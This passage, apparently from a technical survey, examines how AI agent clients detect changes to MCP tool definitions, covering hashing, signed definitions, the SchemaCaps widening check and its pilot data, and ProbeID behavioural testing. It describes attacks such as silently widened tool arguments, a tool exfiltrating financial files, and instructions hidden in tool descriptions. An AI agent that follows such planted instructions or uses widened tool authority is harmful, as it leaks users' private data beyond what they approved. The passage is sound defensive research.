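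Which changes are detected depends on what goes into the hash. Vercel's *ai@7.0.19*, a July 2026 release of a toolkit for building AI applications, added a function that hashes a tool's description, input schema and title. The application still has to store the hashes and decide what to do about a mismatch. FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting* explains that FastMCP, a toolkit for building tool servers, offers no single standard hash because some systems need to track only the schema, while others also need to track the description or version.

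A hash of a tool's definition doesn't cover the tool's code. For a local tool, the client can also pin a hash of the software package, which detects any change to the packaged code. The client never receives a remote tool's code, so Kraishan recommends at least pinning the host that the client connects to and requiring new consent if the host changes.

A hash also doesn't establish who wrote the definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that each publisher sign its tool definitions with a private key. The signed text includes a version number and the permissions the tool requires. When a client receives a definition, it goes through these checks:

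1. If the signature is invalid, reject the tool.
2. If the version is the one the user approved but the hash of the content differs, report tampering and ask again.
3. If the version is newer, ask the user to approve it.
4. If the version is older, follow the owner's policy, which may be to allow it, warn or block it.

The signature stops a stranger from passing off a hostile tool as a known publisher's, as long as the publisher's key stays secret. The version check stops a publisher from quietly editing a tool's definition. It is weaker against the attack Bhatt and colleagues use as an illustration, in which an approved wallpaper tool starts uploading the user's financial documents, because the tool can do this without any change to its definition. They suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. An honest developer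 who changed the contract would then have to publish a new version, but a dishonest one could add the upload without changing it.

ETDI also asks about every new version, including corrected typos, so it gives users plenty of practice in approving without reading.

### SchemaCaps: asking only when authority grows

Desktop Commander is a tool server that lets agents run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took two arguments, the command and a time limit, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which accepted any text. This let the agent choose which program interprets the command, a change that the usual test for software updates would miss because every old call still worked. Owners who had written rules about safe commands wrote them for one interpreter, and the same text may do something different in another.

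Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *SchemaCaps*, propose keeping an approval only if the update adds no new authority that is visible in the schema. Let S be the approved schema, S′ the new one, and [S] the set of calls that S accepts. An update is backward compatible if:

`[S] ⊆ [S′]`

Now let K be the arguments that carry authority, meaning that their values can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf it acts or how it runs. Let π_K[S] be all the combinations of values that those arguments can take in accepted calls. An update is non-amplifying if:

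`π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]`

A compatible update accepts everything the old schema did and may accept more, while a non-amplifying update allows nothing new for the arguments in K.

The values here are effective values. If a call omits an argument, its effective value is the default declared in the schema, or ⊥ if the schema declares none. ⊥ means that the server chooses the value. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, the only possible value of `shell` was ⊥. In version 0.1.35, it could be ⊥ or any text, so the update amplifies.

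By default, K contains every argument, because a server could give a dangerous argument a harmless name. It also contains an entry for any undeclared arguments that a schema accepts. The owner can mark individual arguments, such as a page number in a list of search results, as inert.

#### When arguments can be checked one at a time

Comparing whole combinations of values is hard, so SchemaCaps checks each argument separately. This is safe only if the arguments in the old schema vary independently of each other:

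`π_K[S] = π_a[S] × π_b[S] × …`, for all the arguments a, b, … in K

Suppose the old schema required every call to include `id`, `full_path` or both, and the new one requires neither. The old schema already let a call omit either one, so checking each argument separately would find no change. But a call can now omit both, which leaves the server to choose the target. When the old schema ties arguments together like this, SchemaCaps prompts the user to decide.

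#### The rule, step by step

When a tool changes, the client does the following:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed, if somebody has relabelled one of the tool's arguments as inert, or if the server no longer declares the tool read-only or has raised another of its risk labels.
2. Keep the approval if the schema is identical, even if the description has changed.
3. Suspend the tool if the old schema ties arguments together, or if part of either schema refers to something the client can't find.
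4. Go through every argument not marked inert. Suspend the tool if the argument is new and the old schema rejected extra arguments, or if it has become optional, newly accepts an empty value or has a different default. Do the same if a required argument has disappeared, or if the schema has started to accept undeclared arguments.
5. For each remaining argument, check that the new schema allows only values that the old one allowed. If the check fails or can't give an answer, suspend the tool.
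6. If everything passes, attach the approval to the new schema and record the decision in a signed log.

The client hides a suspended tool from the agent and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, tighten the rules on its arguments or reject it. Ameur and colleagues proved that if every individual check gives the right answer, authority cannot build up over a series of updates that each pass the check.

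Suppose the bug-fixing agent's code-hosting server has a tool for opening pull requests, and the tool's schema rejects undeclared arguments. The table shows two possible updates to the tool.

| | Approved schema | Harmless update | Widening update |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repo` | Any text, required | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `branch` | Any text, required | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `title` | Any text, required | At most 100 characters | Unchanged |
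| `target_repo` | Not accepted | Not accepted | Any text, optional |
| Do all old calls still work? | | No, long titles fail | Yes |
| Decision under SchemaCaps | | Keep the approval | Suspend the tool and ask |

The widening update lets the agent send a pull request from one repository to another. If the developer's policy allows the tool whenever `repo` is the shop project, it will still allow a call that sends the shop's private code to a public repository, because the policy doesn't restrict `target_repo`. A client that looked only for broken calls would interrupt the developer unnecessarily about long titles and accept `target_repo` without the new approval it needs.

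SchemaCaps also requires some unnecessary approvals. If the server added an optional color argument for labelling pull requests, the client would suspend the tool until the developer approved the update, unless the developer had already marked that argument as inert.

### What the pilot found

Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The servers were the official reference servers and some popular third-party ones. The researchers compared each release with the next and found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input schema had changed. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared arguments.

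Many of the 412 were probably harmless. To find the serious ones, the researchers used a program that flags arguments by name, and it flagged 84 changes. Two researchers then labelled a sample of arguments separately, and a third settled the disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found 10 that the program had missed, so at least 76 compatible updates added or widened an argument that carries authority. Judging arguments by name is risky because it can miss ones like `saveScript`, which the program did not flag.

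The next table compares how often each rule would have asked users to approve an existing tool again.

| Rule | New approvals requested | Compatible widenings let through |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 0 |
| Ask only when old calls break | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps produced 645 questions, only 28 more than the compatibility rule, but the two sets of questions were mostly about different updates. At least 412 of the SchemaCaps questions concerned changes that the compatibility rule would have accepted without a question. Pinning the schema catches the same widenings but nearly doubles the number of questions, because it also triggers one when a tool becomes more restrictive.

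A simpler version of the check keeps an approval only if the new schema accepts no call that the old one rejected. It would have requested approval 693 times, so most of the reduction in requests comes from looking only for newly accepted calls. However, it ignores effective values, and it accepted 22 changes without requesting approval where SchemaCaps requested it. SchemaCaps classified seven of these changes as widenings and could not determine whether the other 15 were.

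All 84 serious changes flagged in the pilot came from six third-party servers, and none came from the official servers. Two of the six accounted for 62 of the changes. One, for automating mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. The other, for tracking software errors, added a regional server address to 15. The pilot shows that such widenings occur in popular software, but because so few servers produced them, an owner can't use it to estimate how often they will occur in a different set of servers.

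The counts are also a poor guide to how many prompts a person would see, because they are per tool, and a client could combine 37 identical changes in one release into a single question. But the releases also introduced 907 new tools, and all four rules require approval for those. Nobody has tested whether people read these prompts more carefully, and Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions still encourage people to approve automatically.

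The rule also has technical limits. In a separate test on 600 artificial schema changes, an earlier version silently accepted 27 of the 330 widenings. The researchers fixed the two causes, and the new version missed none of those widenings and none of the 333 in a second set. But no program can compare every possible pair of schemas correctly, and this one relies partly on a random search for counterexamples.

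Ignoring descriptions is more debatable. It accounts for much of the reduction in questions, since 807 of the 2,004 questions under full pinning were about new descriptions or titles alone. But an agent chooses its actions partly from descriptions, as with the updated train-search tool, and a hostile server can put instructions in them. An owner who doesn't trust a server should probably pin its descriptions too and accept the extra questions.

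### What clients do when an approved tool widens

Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight products at the end of September 2026. They built a server whose file-reading tool changes mid-session. The tool keeps its name and description, but loses a restriction on which files it may read and gains an argument for sending data to a web address. They tested four of the products with this server, examined the code of a fifth, and read the documentation of the other three.

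None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked for a new approval because authority had grown:

- The official MCP toolkits for Python and TypeScript accepted calls that used the new argument.
- Vercel's toolkit did the same by default. Its optional check reports that a tool has changed, but not whether the change adds authority.
- VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, ties approvals to an identifier based on the tool's name, so they survive the change.
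- Claude Code refreshes its list when a server announces a change, and its permission rules match tools by name, according to its documentation.
- The security scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so it gave no warning. Its developers later removed the check.

The other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, are closed products whose documentation doesn't cover the question.

ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, takes the opposite approach. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported that even a small change to one tool's description, made after publishing an app, never appeared in ChatGPT. A reply on OpenAI's forum confirmed that this was intended. ChatGPT stores the reviewed definitions as a snapshot, and any change to them needs a new submission and review.

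Companies' private apps work similarly, and an administrator publishes the changes. According to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed's forum post *MCP App updates / notification*, ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an update is waiting. If the server has changed in an incompatible way, users get errors until somebody publishes the new definitions. A snapshot prevents the definition from widening silently, but some tools break, and the server's code can still change.

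### The same definition with a different effect

A new server release can behave differently even when the relevant definitions a client sees haven't changed. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran the same calls against different releases of real MCP servers. Two releases of the official Git server had the same definition for the tested tool, but the November 2025 release treated one argument as a command option and created a file, while the December release rejected the call. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, an MCP server for databases, changed data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 blocked the change.

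In both cases the newer release was safer, so the danger would come from an operator rolling back to an older version after a fault, or pinning the older version so that it stays in use.

The effect of a call can even change while it waits for approval. Kim and Kang had GPT-5.6 Sol prepare a call that left out the recipient, because the tool's description specified a safe default. While the call awaited approval, the server changed the default. In all 12 such trials, the approved call went to the new recipient.

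Their remedy analyses the server's source code to work out what each waiting call would do under the new version. They tested it on six waiting calls, three of which would have become public instead of private after the switch. Pinning the exact version stopped all six calls, and approving the new release as a whole let all six through. The analysis stopped only the three that would have become public. It needs the server's source code and a reviewed profile of how that code works, so it can't help with a remote service whose operator keeps the code private.

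### ProbeID: testing a tool by its answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, treat the tool as a closed box. When the owner first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test calls and stores the answers. Later it repeats some or all of these calls and measures how much the answers differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. It accepts the tool if:

`average difference ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)`

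Here, s is how much the tool's answers varied when nothing had changed, m is the number of test calls, and δ is the tolerated probability of error, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. The square root allows for chance in which calls were selected, and is about 0.24 with 32 calls and 0.06 with 512.

In one test, a replacement for a tool that converts units of density returned a wrong number in most of its answers. Each answer has several fields, and only one was wrong, so the average difference was 0.18. If a tool's answers normally never vary, a replacement with that average difference passes a check of 32 calls but fails one of 512. If each answer with any difference counts as 1, the average rises to 0.88, and 32 calls are enough to catch the replacement. This stricter comparison works well for calculators but is much less useful for a weather service, whose answers change all the time.

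Chen and colleagues then gave an agent 16 tasks that relied on four servers for calculations and unit conversions. They replaced the servers with altered versions that had the same definitions as the originals.

| | No check | Up to 512 test calls per tool | Up to 32 test calls, any difference counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 | 20 | 22 |
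| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Test calls made | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

The benchmark could hardly have detected whether the checks' refusals made tasks fail, because it counted even runs with wrong values as successes. Every run had a success rate of 100%, with or without the checks. The clearer drawbacks are the refused calls and the test calls, in addition to more than 76,000 calls to record the original answers. The checks refused no calls when the original servers were in place.

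All the wrong values that got past the 512-call check came from two tools, and more test calls of the same kind would not have caught them. One tool does calculations on matrices the agent stored earlier. The test calls referred to matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered versions returned the same error. The other tool converts units in batches. ProbeID could construct only seven different test calls for it, and none of them triggered the fault.

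Chen and colleagues also monitored 59 tools on 16 public servers for eleven weeks, with every server pinned to one version. Seven tools still changed their answers. Three reported the weather, and a fourth, which recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, drifted until none of its answers matched the originals. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because a package they depended on was not pinned. None of the changes looked malicious, but they show that a check on behaviour can flag ordinary maintenance. In another test, the researchers changed only the wording of tools' error messages, and ProbeID rejected all 16 tools whose answers this affected.

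### Why limits outside the tool have to cover the rest

ProbeID examines only what a tool returns. A tool that gives the right answer and also sends a copy of the user's file to a stranger would pass every time. A hostile server could also behave normally until it receives a particular file or password that no test call contains. Some tools are safe to test only in a sandbox, since a test call to the publishing tool would publish a package.

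Limits on the tool's surroundings apply to what the tool does, regardless of its definition and answers. If the developer misses the update that adds `target_repo`, the code-hosting service still refuses a pull request to any repository other than the shop's, because the session token covers only that one. The sandbox's network limits also still apply to every local tool inside it.

The other checks are still needed alongside these limits. A unit converter can return wrong numbers without breaking any sandbox rule, and an agent that relies on it may write a faulty patch without exceeding its permissions. Comparing answers, running the project's tests or having a colleague review the pull request may catch such a fault. If a remote tool handles private data, the developer can limit what the agent sends it, but no check on the developer's side can establish what the tool's operator does with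 the data afterwards.
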